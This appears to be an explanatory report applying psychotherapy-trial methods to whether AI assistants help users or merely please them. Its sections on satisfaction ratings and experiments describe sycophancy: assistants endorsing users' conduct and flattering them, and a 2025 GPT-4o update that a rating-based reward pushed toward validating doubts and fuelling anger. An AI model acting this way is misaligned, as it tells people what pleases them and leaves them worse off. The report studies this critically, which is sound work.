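# Measuring whether AI assistants benefit their users or only please them: methods from psychotherapy trials

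## The difference between pleasing a user and helping one

People talk to AI assistants for advice, help or support. Some assistants, such as ChatGPT, are general-purpose, and others are built only for mental health. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to a fifth of users regularly ask for personal advice. It is hard to measure whether the advice leaves those users better off, because people tend to like an adviser who is warm or agrees with them, and can do so without benefiting. Psychotherapy researchers have worked on a version of this problem since the 1950s. Their main tool is the randomised trial, which assigns people to conditions by chance so that researchers can attribute later differences to the condition.

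Suppose a user quarrels with a friend and describes the quarrel to two assistants. The first agrees that the friend behaved badly. The second asks how the quarrel looked from the friend's side and suggests that the user may owe an apology. The user rates the first assistant higher. The rating reflects a conversation that was more pleasant and probably felt more useful, but it doesn't show whether the two people are still friends a month later.

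*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with an assistant that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People who got the endorsing version rated its answers about 9% higher and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Whether this lower willingness is harmful depends on who was in the wrong, and the researchers had only one side of each story.

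In this report, satisfaction is how much a user says they liked or valued the assistant. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, affirm or flatter the user whether or not this is warranted. A sycophantic answer can therefore be correct. For example, a user's friend may have behaved badly, but the assistant would have agreed that they did either way. Benefit is the difference between how a user fares with the assistant and how the same user would have fared under a stated alternative.

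### Benefit compared with what?

The definition of benefit involves two outcomes for one person. Write Y(assistant) for how the user is doing some weeks after using the assistant, and Y(alternative) for how the same user would be doing at the same moment had they done something else. Then

benefit = Y(assistant) − Y(alternative).

Only one of these ever happens. The other is the counterfactual, and researchers have to estimate it from other people.

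Researchers also have to choose the comparison, and their choice can change whether an assistant appears to help or harm. Ben Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, illustrates why the choice matters with an experiment on loneliness. People spent 15 minutes talking with GPT-3, talking with an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by roughly the same amount in both talking groups and did not fall in the other two. So GPT-3 helped compared with YouTube, but not compared with a stranger. Tappin has reservations about the study's design and analysis, but they don't affect the point about choosing a comparison.

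Tappin makes the same point about the quarrel experiment. The researchers instructed the disapproving assistant to regard the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and few people in a quarrel would otherwise have consulted anything like that. They would have talked to a spouse or a friend, who might well have taken their side too. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include a neutral assistant, and explain that users often took "neutral" answers as agreement.

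Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did build a neutral version, by having a second model remove validating language from the answers. In one study, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. After a single conversation, those who used the sycophantic one didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. Blame is a different outcome from willingness to apologise, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result. But it raises the possibility that part of the earlier gap arose because the disapproving assistant persuaded people to apologise, rather than because the endorsing one discouraged them.

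Both comparisons are valid, but they suit different questions. A developer choosing between two designs needs to compare them with each other. Someone studying how assistants affect society needs to compare using them with, in Tappin's words, "whatever people would have been doing otherwise".

### Why getting better is not enough

The simpler method of asking users how they feel when they start and again a month later can't show whether the assistant caused any change, even if every user answers honestly.

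Many people recover without help. Among people with untreated depression, 23% no longer have it after three months and 32% after six, according to Whiteford and colleagues, cited in *Outcomes from a pilot psychological therapies service for UK military veterans*.

People also look for help when they feel worse than usual. Mood rises and falls around a person's typical level, so someone who signs up in a bad week will probably score better a few weeks later, whatever happens in between. This is called regression to the mean. Every questionnaire also has some measurement error, which can produce the same effect even if mood doesn't change. A trial that admits only people above a cut-off symptom score lets in some whose scores came out too high that day and turns away others whose scores came out too low. When the researchers measure the admitted group again, its average falls.

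Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues simulated the first version in *Not just spontaneous remission* (2026) and then checked it against patients. In one typical setting, a simulated patient's distance from their usual symptom level is 98% of the previous day's distance, plus random noise. After t days, the average distance is the starting distance times 0.98 to the power t. A patient who signs up one standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) above their usual level is therefore, on average, only about 0.57 standard deviations above it four weeks later, with no treatment.

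The 8,744 real patients had signed up for treatment at an internet clinic in Stockholm. They filled in questionnaires at sign-up and again when treatment began, typically about seven weeks later. Among the 3,452 with depression, the average score on a 54-point scale fell from 25.5 to 23.1 before they had received any therapy, a drop of 0.38 standard deviations. Insomnia scores fell by 0.58 standard deviations. But patients who waited longer improved hardly any more than those who waited briefly. In the simulation, more than three quarters of the drop should depend on waiting time if the main cause is mood drifting back to normal, but the estimate for the real patients with depression was 19%.

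So people's tendency to sign up when they feel worst seems to explain only a small part of the improvement. Huhn and colleagues could not identify what caused the rest. The possible causes they suggest include measurement error, relief at having contacted a clinic, and a tendency to describe symptoms more strongly when asking for help. All of these could also occur when somebody downloads an app. A company that measured its users' mood at sign-up and again a month later would record this improvement, and could in good faith attribute it to its assistant.

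Expecting to improve adds to the change, because it can alter how people feel and how they answer. *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) pooled 37 trials, with 2,900 patients, to try to separate expectation from unaided recovery. Each trial compared no treatment, a placebo and an active treatment. Patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations with no treatment, 0.44 with a placebo and 1.01 with an active treatment. On these figures, 24% of the treated patients' improvement would have happened anyway (0.24 divided by 1.01), and the placebo accounts for another 20%.

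For depression, the estimated share of improvement that happened without treatment was higher, at 35%. This estimate is very uncertain because it comes from three trials with a total of 42 untreated patients, and the confidence interval for those patients runs from a large improvement to a modest worsening. The untreated patients also knew they were getting no treatment, which may have affected their answers. These doubts don't overturn the general finding that, on average, only about half of the improvement after a treatment was due to the treatment.

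### How psychotherapy came to test itself

Psychotherapists met a blunt form of this objection in 1952. Hans Eysenck, a psychologist at the Maudsley Hospital in London, wanted to check what he later called the "alleged efficacy" of psychoanalysis. In *The Effects of Psychotherapy* (1952), he compared published recovery rates for neurotic patients after psychoanalysis, other psychotherapy and no psychiatric treatment, and concluded that patients did just as well without therapy. Bergin, who took part in the argument that followed, dated "two decades of vitriol" from the article, according to *Behaviour Therapy and Behaviour Modification Background and Development*. Eysenck was still defending his conclusion 14 years later.

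Eysenck's question was the right one, but his data could not answer it. The treated and untreated patients came from separate studies, and people who enter psychoanalysis may differ from people who don't in how ill they are, how long they have been ill, and other ways. Those differences could explain a gap in outcomes between the groups, or the lack of one, as easily as the therapy could. Around the same time, the psychiatrist Jerome Frank noticed that the expectations of patients and therapists influenced results, and he called for clearly defined control groups in psychotherapy. Enck and Zipfel (2019) recount this history in *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy*.

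The remedy was to draw both groups from one pool of patients and assign them at random. According to *The evolution of psychotherapy*, such trials became the norm over the 1960s and 1970s. By the end of that period, researchers were pooling the trials' results in meta-analyses, which gave firmer evidence that psychotherapy worked for a range of conditions. The method is now routine. *Selected Trends in Psychotherapy Research* (Rief, Kopp and colleagues, 2022) counted 1,605 randomised trials from 2010 to 2019.

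### The parts of a trial

In a trial, researchers recruit people, measure them, randomly assign them to groups, treat them, measure them again and compare the groups. Luettgau and colleagues did this with an ordinary assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 adults in the United Kingdom, measured their mood and well-being by questionnaire, and randomly assigned them to nine groups. In eight groups, people spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, and the model's instructions varied. The ninth group, used for comparison, talked with it about their hobbies. Everyone answered the questionnaires again straight afterwards, and about 95% did so once more two to three weeks later.

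Three quarters of the people in the advice groups said at follow-up that they had acted on the advice. But right after the conversation, their well-being was slightly lower than that of the hobby group, and at follow-up the researchers detected no difference. Discussing a personal problem therefore had almost no benefit over chatting about hobbies. Everyone in the trial had one of these conversations, so it cannot show how either compares with having no conversation.

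Randomisation is what allows this reading. The improvement in the group with the assistant is roughly a sum:

unaided recovery + regression to the mean + expectation + the assistant's own effect.

Random assignment spreads mild and severe cases, and optimists and pessimists, roughly evenly across the groups, with chance differences that shrink as the trial grows. The comparison group then shows about the same natural recovery and regression to the mean as the treated group, so subtracting its improvement removes both. The subtraction removes the effect of expectation only if people in the comparison group expect just as much from what they get, which is much harder to arrange.

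Random assignment guards against bias only in comparisons between the randomly assigned groups. Luettgau and colleagues also found that people who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but this doesn't show that the advice worked. The same pattern appeared, if anything more strongly, among people who were given suggestions about their hobbies. People who act on advice may be more ready to change, or more eager to report improvement.

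Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers usually convert the result to a common unit, the effect size d:

d = (mean improvement with the assistant − mean improvement in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation.

Final scores can replace improvements, since randomised groups start out about equal. Either way, d depends on how much participants' scores vary. The same two-point advantage gives a d of 0.5 where the standard deviation is 4, and 0.25 where it is 8. The result also depends on whether the formula uses the standard deviation of scores before treatment, of scores after treatment, or of the changes. Harrer, Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized effect sizes are far from "Standardized"*, compared these options on a database of 443 depression trials. The average effect of psychotherapy against control groups ranged from 0.65 to 1.24, depending on the formula.

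The running example is an invented trial in which researchers randomise 400 people with low mood, 200 to an assistant and 200 to a sham. A sham is a comparison condition that matches the real one in contact, time and plausibility but lacks the ingredient under test. The outcome is the score on the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire on depressive symptoms that runs from 0 to 27, where higher is worse. By the end of the trial, the assistant group has improved by 6 points and the sham group by 5. The standard deviation is 5 points, so the effect size, d, is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2.

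### Where the analogy strains

A therapy trial usually starts from a named complaint and has an end date. The Stockholm patients had signed up for help with a specific condition, such as depression, panic disorder or insomnia. Each condition had its own questionnaire, and the treatments lasted 9 to 13 weeks, so the researchers had little to decide about what to measure or when.

A general assistant has no single complaint to treat and no set end of treatment. The same person may ask it about a rash, a cover letter and a quarrel in one week. Luettgau and colleagues dealt with this by combining ten questionnaires into a single well-being score, which is reasonable, but good career advice could help someone without changing that score within three weeks. A trial organised around one complaint could also miss effects on other parts of a person's life. When Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss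 personal matters with an assistant over three weeks, those who used the sycophantic version ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Nobody knows whether that gap would grow or level off over a year, and without a set end of treatment there is no natural time to check.

The alternative is just as loosely defined. Somebody who doesn't get therapy may get another treatment, or wait. For an everyday chatbot, as Tappin points out, the alternative is anything else a person might have done with the time, and it changes as more people use assistants. A friend they would have called, for example, may be busy with a chatbot too. Anyone running a trial of an assistant has to choose which complaint to measure, when to measure it and what to compare the assistant with, and the result holds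 for those choices. In the invented trial, the complaint is easy to choose because all 400 people have low mood and one questionnaire covers it.

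## What satisfaction ratings do and do not show

The Client Satisfaction Questionnaire (CSQ-8) is one of the most widely used measures of whether patients liked a mental health service. Its eight questions cover the quality of the service, whether it was the kind the patient wanted, how far it met their needs, whether they would recommend it to a friend, how much help they got, whether it helped them deal with their problems, how satisfied they are overall, and whether they would come back. Each answer scores from 1 to 4, so totals run from 8 to 32.

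Most people give high scores. Pedersen, Havnen and colleagues (2022), in *A digital Norwegian version of the client satisfaction questionnaire 8*, collected answers from 338 outpatients at a clinic in Trondheim. The average was 23.67, and the most common total was the maximum, which 10.4% of patients gave. In earlier studies of the Dutch and Spanish versions, 13% and 20% gave the maximum. *Effectiveness of cognitive behavioral therapy* reported a higher average, 29.1, among 25 clients of trainee therapists. *Helping Opioid Use Disorder and PTSD with Exposure (HOPE)*, a pilot study of a therapy for people with both opioid addiction and post-traumatic stress, recorded an average of 27.83 at the first session, before most of the treatment had taken place, and 31.24 by the twelfth.

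Scores this close to the top leave little room for a better treatment to score higher, which researchers call a ceiling effect. A high total can also hide a specific complaint. In Trondheim, 87% of patients chose one of the two more favourable answers when asked whether they would recommend the clinic to a friend, but only 64% did so when asked how far it had met their needs. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire measures general satisfaction well but may miss dissatisfaction with particular parts of a treatment. The patients' own therapists could also see their answers, so some patients may have answered more favourably out of politeness.

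### Do satisfied patients improve more?

More satisfied patients do improve more on average, but the link is loose. In the Trondheim sample, the correlation between satisfaction and improvement in symptoms of depression and anxiety was 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Measuring patient satisfaction with four items* (Pedersen, Skliarova and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.46 among 467 later patients at the same clinic, using only four of the eight questions.

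Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. That share is about 13% in the first sample (0.355²) and 21% in the second (0.457²), although both correlations are between patients' rankings, so these are shares of the variation in rank. Most of the variation in satisfaction is therefore related to something other than how much patients' symptoms changed. As a rough guide, if the scores followed bell curves, the more satisfied of two randomly chosen patients would also be the one who had improved more about 62% of the time in the first sample and 66% in the second, compared with 50% if satisfaction and improvement were unrelated.

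Even these modest correlations may overstate how closely satisfaction tracks improvement. Patients reported their satisfaction and their final symptoms together, straight after treatment ended, so someone having a good day might have answered both more favourably. In the second sample, satisfaction correlated more strongly, at 0.53, with how well patients were functioning at the end, but this measure doesn't account for how well they were functioning at the start. A patient who arrived fairly well and stayed that way could be very satisfied without having gained much.

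Some older studies found little or no link. *Relationship of Satisfaction to Symptom Change, Follow-Up Adjustment, and Clinical Significance* (Pekarik and Wolff, 1996) studied 152 adults at three community mental health centres. Clients' satisfaction did not correlate significantly with their own reports of change, and correlated only weakly with their therapists' ratings. With 152 people, any correlation above about 0.16 would have been significant, so a link as strong as the Norwegian ones would probably have shown up unless many clients were missing at follow-up.

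*The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* (Bloch-Elkouby, Eubanks and colleagues, 2019) cites a more troubling result from that study and another by Lunnen and Ogles. Clients who had got worse during therapy were as likely to be satisfied with it as clients who had improved or recovered.

Lambert, Salzer and Bickman (1998), in *Clinical Outcome, Consumer Satisfaction, and Ad Hoc Ratings of Improvement*, also found that satisfaction was unrelated to measured change among 199 adolescents in treatment. Many clinics simply ask whether the patient got better, so the study tested that question too. Parents' answers were more closely related to their satisfaction than to the measured change in their child. When an assistant ends a conversation by asking "Did this help?", users' answers may likewise reflect their satisfaction more than any benefit.

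Other researchers did find that satisfied patients had better outcomes. Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues cite Kazdin, and Ihilevich and Gleser, for this finding. *Patient Satisfaction, Use of Services, and One-Year Outcomes* cites research at a veterans' hospital in which inpatients' satisfaction was associated with improvements in symptoms, functioning and quality of life.

The studies may disagree partly because of who reported the change. *Relationship of Youth Satisfaction With Mental Health Services and Changes in Symptoms* (2003) followed 369 people aged 9 to 18. Their satisfaction was weakly related to the change they reported themselves, and unrelated to the change reported by their parents or an interviewer. This suggests that correlations are higher when the same person supplies both measures. But Pekarik and Wolff found that satisfaction was linked only to the therapists' ratings,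 so this can't be the whole explanation. Together, the studies support a correlation between zero and moderate.

### Why ratings cannot rank two treatments

Even if the higher Norwegian figure is right and satisfied patients do tend to be the ones who improved, we can't conclude that a treatment probably works better than another because patients rate it higher. The correlation is among people who had the same treatment, so it doesn't show that differences in ratings between treatments reflect differences in how well they work.

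The invented trial, with its improvements of 6 points for the assistant and 5 for the sham, can show how the two come apart. Suppose that everyone also fills in the CSQ-8, and that in both groups

rating = appeal + 0.4 × improvement + chance variation.

Appeal is whatever makes people like a treatment regardless of how much they improve, such as a warm manner or a habit of agreeing. The correlation of 0.36 implies roughly the figure of 0.4 if the standard deviation is 6 points for ratings and 5 points for improvements (0.36 × 6 ÷ 5 = 0.43).

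If the sham is more agreeable than the assistant, with an appeal of 23 against 20, the assistant's average rating is 20 + 0.4 × 6 = 22.4 and the sham's is 23 + 0.4 × 5 = 25. The sham is rated 2.6 points higher, although its users improved less. Within each group, people who improved more still gave higher ratings, as in Trondheim.

The assistant's one-point advantage on the PHQ-9 adds only 0.4 points to its satisfaction rating, on a scale that spans 24 points. The sham therefore gets the higher rating if its greater appeal adds more than 0.4 points. Two reasonable treatments often differ little in benefit but can differ a lot in manner.

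Satisfaction ratings don't show which treatment helps more, even in a randomised trial. If researchers assign people by chance and one group gives higher ratings, the treatment caused the difference, but the researchers have only learned which treatment people like more.

### How ratings enter the training of assistants

AI companies run comparisons like this routinely. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version of a model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the current one. If users are assigned to versions at random, the test is a randomised trial. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the measures the company uses in these tests: thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. All of these measure satisfaction or engagement (how often and how long people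 use an assistant).

Ratings can also affect what the model learns. In one stage of training, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt and a set of reward signals scores them. Training then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the company has to decide how much weight each one gets.

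In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT. The update's training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

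OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed.

The process it describes is easy to understand using the formula above, though. Training that rewards high ratings will increase whatever raises them. If appeal is easier to increase than benefit, the model will mostly learn to be appealing. A correlation between liking and benefit in ordinary answers may then largely disappear in answers from a model trained to be liked.

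Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should catch advice that people come to regret, but it would miss cases like the therapy clients who got worse and were still satisfied when researchers asked them. In its later account, OpenAI went further and committed to blocking releases over problems in a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

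### Experiments that measured both liking and effects

OpenAI's account doesn't show whether users of the withdrawn model were worse off. Two groups of researchers have since run experiments that measured both how much people liked a sycophantic assistant and how it affected them.

Cheng and colleagues first measured how common sycophancy is in 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One part of the test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. How serious this is depends on whether the forum's judgment is the right standard. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

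The researchers used a few of these conflicts in two experiments with 1,605 people. Participants imagined themselves in the writer's place and read a reply that either endorsed the writer's actions or agreed with the Reddit verdict. Unlike the experiment on real quarrels, these experiments had an outside verdict on who was at fault.

In two experiments, people who read the endorsing reply felt 62% and 43% more in the right, and were 28% and 21% less willing to make amends. Both effects were smaller in the experiment on real quarrels, where people felt 25% more in the right. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

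Across the three experiments, people rated the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher for quality. They trusted the assistant more and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Many described it as "objective" or "fair", so they don't seem to have rated it highly because they recognised the flattery and enjoyed it. In one experiment the researchers told some readers that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Readers rated the supposed AI lower, but its reply changed their judgement just as much, so the ratings were a poor guide to how much the advice influenced them.

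These experiments did not include a neutral assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one. They ran five preregistered studies, all using GPT-4o, with 3,075 people in early 2026.

In the first study, 228 people reported what kinds of support they look for when they need advice. They wanted much more emotional support (understanding and care) and esteem support (validation and recognition of their strengths) from someone close to them than from an AI. They wanted information about equally from both. In the second study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two versions and rated the support they received. The sycophantic version scored higher on emotional and esteem support, which people mainly want from friends and family. It also left people more certain about what to do, but they did not find it more informative.

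In the third study, with 592 people, participants expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same situation after talking to the sycophantic version (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough (d = 0.26).

The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to the sycophantic version, the neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about topics such as relationships, careers and habits. The table compares the ratings from the second study with the fourth study's results after three weeks. Every figure is the effect size for the sycophantic version compared with the neutral one, and a minus sign means the sycophantic group scored lower.

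| What the researchers measured | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|
| **Ratings of the assistant after one conversation** | |
| Esteem support | 0.73 |
| Emotional support | 0.54 |
| Certainty | 0.39 |
| Information | 0.07 (not significant) |
| **The user's life after three weeks** | |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 (not significant) |
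| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 |

During the three weeks, people with the sycophantic version consistently found their conversations more helpful, felt better after them and were more inclined to act on the advice. They also became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to friends and family. The researchers found no sign of an increase in intellectual humility, which they had looked for because earlier work found one in people who feel understood by those close to them. General mood did not differ between the groups either. So the version that people rated as more helpful had no detectable advantage on these measures of how they were doing, and it did slightly worse on one.

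That one result needs some caution because the difference was small and satisfaction with social interactions was an exploratory measure, one the researchers planned to record but did not include in their main tests. They also wrote the conversation topics around actions of doubtful wisdom, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, because agreement is most likely to do harm there. The result may not hold for people who mostly ask an assistant about recipes and spreadsheets. The lack of any advantage for the sycophantic version is harder to dismiss, since there were 12 conversations in which one could have appeared.

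In the fifth study, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Participants reasonably answered the question they were asked, but a company would be wrong to treat their choice as evidence about the quality of the advice.

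### The case for ratings

Satisfaction ratings still have value. People value feeling understood for its own sake, and it is a large part of why they talk to friends about their problems. If someone feels better for an evening after talking to an assistant, that is a benefit even if nothing else changes, and a trial that measured only symptoms would miss it.

Users also know things that no questionnaire covers. The PHQ-9, for example, has no question on whether an assistant helped someone understand a letter from their landlord or prepare for a difficult phone call. When Pedersen and colleagues added two open questions to the CSQ-8, a third of the Trondheim patients wrote something. Bad ratings may be especially informative. OpenAI still regards the thumbs-down as useful because it usually means something went wrong.

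A patient whose scores got worse may still be right to be satisfied. Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues describe a man of 60 who finished 30 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy with worse symptoms and more trouble in his relationships. He was very satisfied with the therapy and thought he had got worse because it was ending. The researchers cite Dimidjian and Hollon's argument that a treatment can succeed while the patient declines, if the patient would have declined further without it. This fits the definition of benefit as a comparison with an alternative. But the man could not know how he would have been without therapy, so neither his satisfaction nor his scores can show whether it helped him.

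The most practical argument is that a treatment can't help people who abandon it. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which more satisfied patients were more likely to stick to treatment and dissatisfied patients were more likely to drop out. *Patient Satisfaction, Use of Services, and One-Year Outcomes* cites a study by Druss and colleagues at another veterans' hospital. In that study, patients who were more satisfied with their working relationship with staff were more likely to get follow-up care, got it sooner and were less likely to return to hospital. These are correlations, and patients who were less ill to begin with may have found it easier to like the staff and to stay out of hospital. Still, a bad experience plausibly puts people off seeking help.

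This argument is weaker for assistants. Trials may have shown that the treatment a psychiatric patient returns for works, whereas a pleasant assistant may or may not help the people who return to it. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more eager to return to the version that made them less willing to apologise. Satisfaction may also lead people to seek less help elsewhere. In Ibrahim and colleagues' third study, participants who had talked to the sycophantic assistant felt less need to discuss their problem further with a friend, partner or relative.

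## Choosing a comparison group

Researchers can put a comparison group on a waiting list, measure it without treating it, leave it in its usual care, or give it reading material or another treatment. Each choice rules out some explanations for an improvement, such as unaided recovery, regression to the mean or expectation, but leaves others. Even an improvement due to the assistant can have several causes, such as a daily routine, a sympathetic conversation or a particular therapeutic technique.

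### What each comparison removes

Depression researchers have most often used a waiting list as the comparison group. Barth, Munder and colleagues (2013), in *Comparative Efficacy of Seven Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Patients with Depression*, pooled 198 trials, 75 of which used a waiting list. People on the list fill in the same questionnaires as the treated group and get the treatment once the trial is over. Comparing the two groups therefore removes the effects of unaided recovery and regression to the mean, and any effect of answering the questionnaires. It doesn't remove the effect of expectation, because people on the list know their treatment hasn't begun. It also can't separate the effect of a technique from the effects of the attention and routine that come with any treatment.

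An assessment-only group fills in the questionnaires but is not promised treatment. This comparison rules out the same explanations as a waiting list and leaves the same ones open, except that participants have no reason to put off other efforts to get better, because they aren't waiting for treatment.

In a usual-care group, people carry on with whatever they would ordinarily get, which might be medication, therapy, an occasional doctor's appointment or almost nothing. Comparing a new treatment with usual care removes the effects of ordinary help, natural recovery and regression to the mean from the result, but not the effects of any extra hope people place in the treatment or any extra attention they get from it. The main difficulty is that usual care differs so much from place to place. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies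 for depression*, examined how much usual-care groups improved in 152 trials and found that chance accounted for only about 4% of the variation between them. An assistant that adds little to usual care in a well-served city could add a lot where services are scarce.

Giving the comparison group educational material, such as a leaflet or a website, also controls for the effect of receiving information. It controls for expectation only if people believe that reading will help them as much as the assistant would, which is unlikely when one group gets a leaflet and the other a lively chatbot. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026) gives this pairing as an example of a poorly matched comparison.

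*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a recent trial that gave its comparison group something clearly not a treatment, a monthly delivery of children's books. The other group received a chatbot on maternal health. The 400 participants, all in the United States, belonged to ethnic minorities and were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. After a year, PHQ-9 depression scores were 0.23 points lower in the chatbot group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.05 points lower to 0.59 points higher. Anxiety scores did not differ either.

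Few people expect children's books to relieve depression, so expectation could have explained a better result for the chatbot. The chatbot did not outperform the books despite that advantage, which makes the result more convincing than a success would have been. The interval is consistent with an average benefit of about a point at most. But the trial enrolled people because they were pregnant or new parents, whether or not they were depressed, and many may have had few symptoms to relieve.

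Comparing a treatment with a rival treatment rules out the most alternative explanations. Both groups get attention, a routine and something they can believe in, so a difference between them probably comes from what the treatments do differently, although people may still expect more from one than the other. But if the two groups improve equally, the trial can't show whether both treatments work or neither does. Researchers can also pick a weak rival. Barth and colleagues discuss this problem with supportive counselling, in which a therapist listens and offers empathy but teaches no particular technique. In many trials, the researchers never meant it to be therapeutic. It did slightly worse than some other therapies, but Barth and colleagues cite a later analysis in which the gap disappeared after adjusting for which therapy the researchers favoured.

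### One assistant, three effect sizes

In the invented trial, the assistant group improves by 6 points and the sham group by 5. Suppose that similar people would have improved by 2 points on a waiting list and by 3 in usual care, and that the standard deviation is still 5 points.

| Comparison group | Its improvement | Assistant's advantage | Effect size (d) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
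| Waiting list | 2 points | 4 points | 0.8 | 25 |
| Usual care | 3 points | 3 points | 0.6 | 45 |
| Sham | 5 points | 1 point | 0.2 | 400 |

By convention, a d of 0.8 is large and a d of 0.2 is small, so a company could truthfully report a large effect and a critic a small one for the same assistant and the same 6 points of improvement.

The last column uses a rule of thumb that each group in a trial needs about n = 16 ÷ d² people. With n people in each group, the difference between the groups' averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For that, the true effect, d, has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is the 1.96 needed to reach the usual 5% significance threshold plus 0.84 to pass it 80% of the time. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7 ÷ d², which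 rounds to 16 ÷ d². Detecting an effect half as large therefore takes four times as many people.

With 200 people per group, the invented trial has eight times as many people as it would need for a comparison with a waiting list, but only half as many as it needs for a comparison with a sham. The standard error of the difference is 5 × √(2/200) = 0.5 points. If the assistant's true advantage over the sham is 1 point, the trial would reach significance only about half the time. The observed difference of 1 point has a 95% confidence interval from just above 0 to just under 2, so the true advantage could be almost nothing or nearly twice the observed difference.

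Trials that are too small also tend to overestimate the effect when they find a significant one. An estimate in this trial has to reach nearly 1 point to be significant, so the significant estimates would average about 1.4 points when the true effect is 1. If journals mostly publish significant results, readers mostly see exaggerated estimates. This may partly explain why Barth and colleagues found that effects were smaller by 0.33 in trials with at least 50 people per group, although the larger trials were also better conducted.

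Researchers have a strong incentive to avoid sham comparisons, because funding for 100 participants is enough for an adequate trial against a waiting list or usual care but very unlikely to be enough for one against a sham.

### Why therapies look better against waiting lists

Published trials of psychotherapy follow the same pattern as the invented one. Cuijpers and colleagues pooled 333 trials of therapy for adult depression, with 41,480 participants. The average effect size was 0.95 in trials with a waiting list and 0.63 in trials with usual care. (These and most of the pooled figures below are Hedges' g, a version of d with a small correction for sample size.)

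The gap in effect sizes seems to come more from the comparison groups than from better therapies or easier-to-help participants in the trials with waiting lists. People in therapy improved by similar amounts in both sets of trials, 1.52 standard deviations where the comparison was a waiting list and 1.44 where it was usual care. People on waiting lists improved by 0.37 standard deviations, and people in usual care by 0.64. Trials with waiting lists also recruited more often from the general public and tested guided self-help more often, but adjusting for such differences did not remove the gap. The difference between the comparison groups was no longer statistically significant after a correction for unpublished trials, so it is less certain than the difference in effect sizes, which remained significant after the same correction.

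Barth and colleagues reached a similar figure by another method, network meta-analysis. If some trials compare a therapy with a waiting list and others compare the same therapy with usual care, the method can combine them to estimate how usual care compares with a waiting list. In their network of seven therapies, effect sizes ran from 0.62 to 0.92 against waiting lists and from 0.29 to 0.59 against usual care. Usual care and placebo each beat the waiting list by 0.33. None of the 198 trials compared either one directly with a waiting list, so this figure depends on the sets of trials being otherwise alike.

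Even supportive counselling beat the waiting list, with an effect size of 0.62. In trials with at least 50 people per group, the effect fell to 0.29 and was no longer statistically significant. Still, the result suggests that an assistant could do well against a waiting list just by listening sympathetically.

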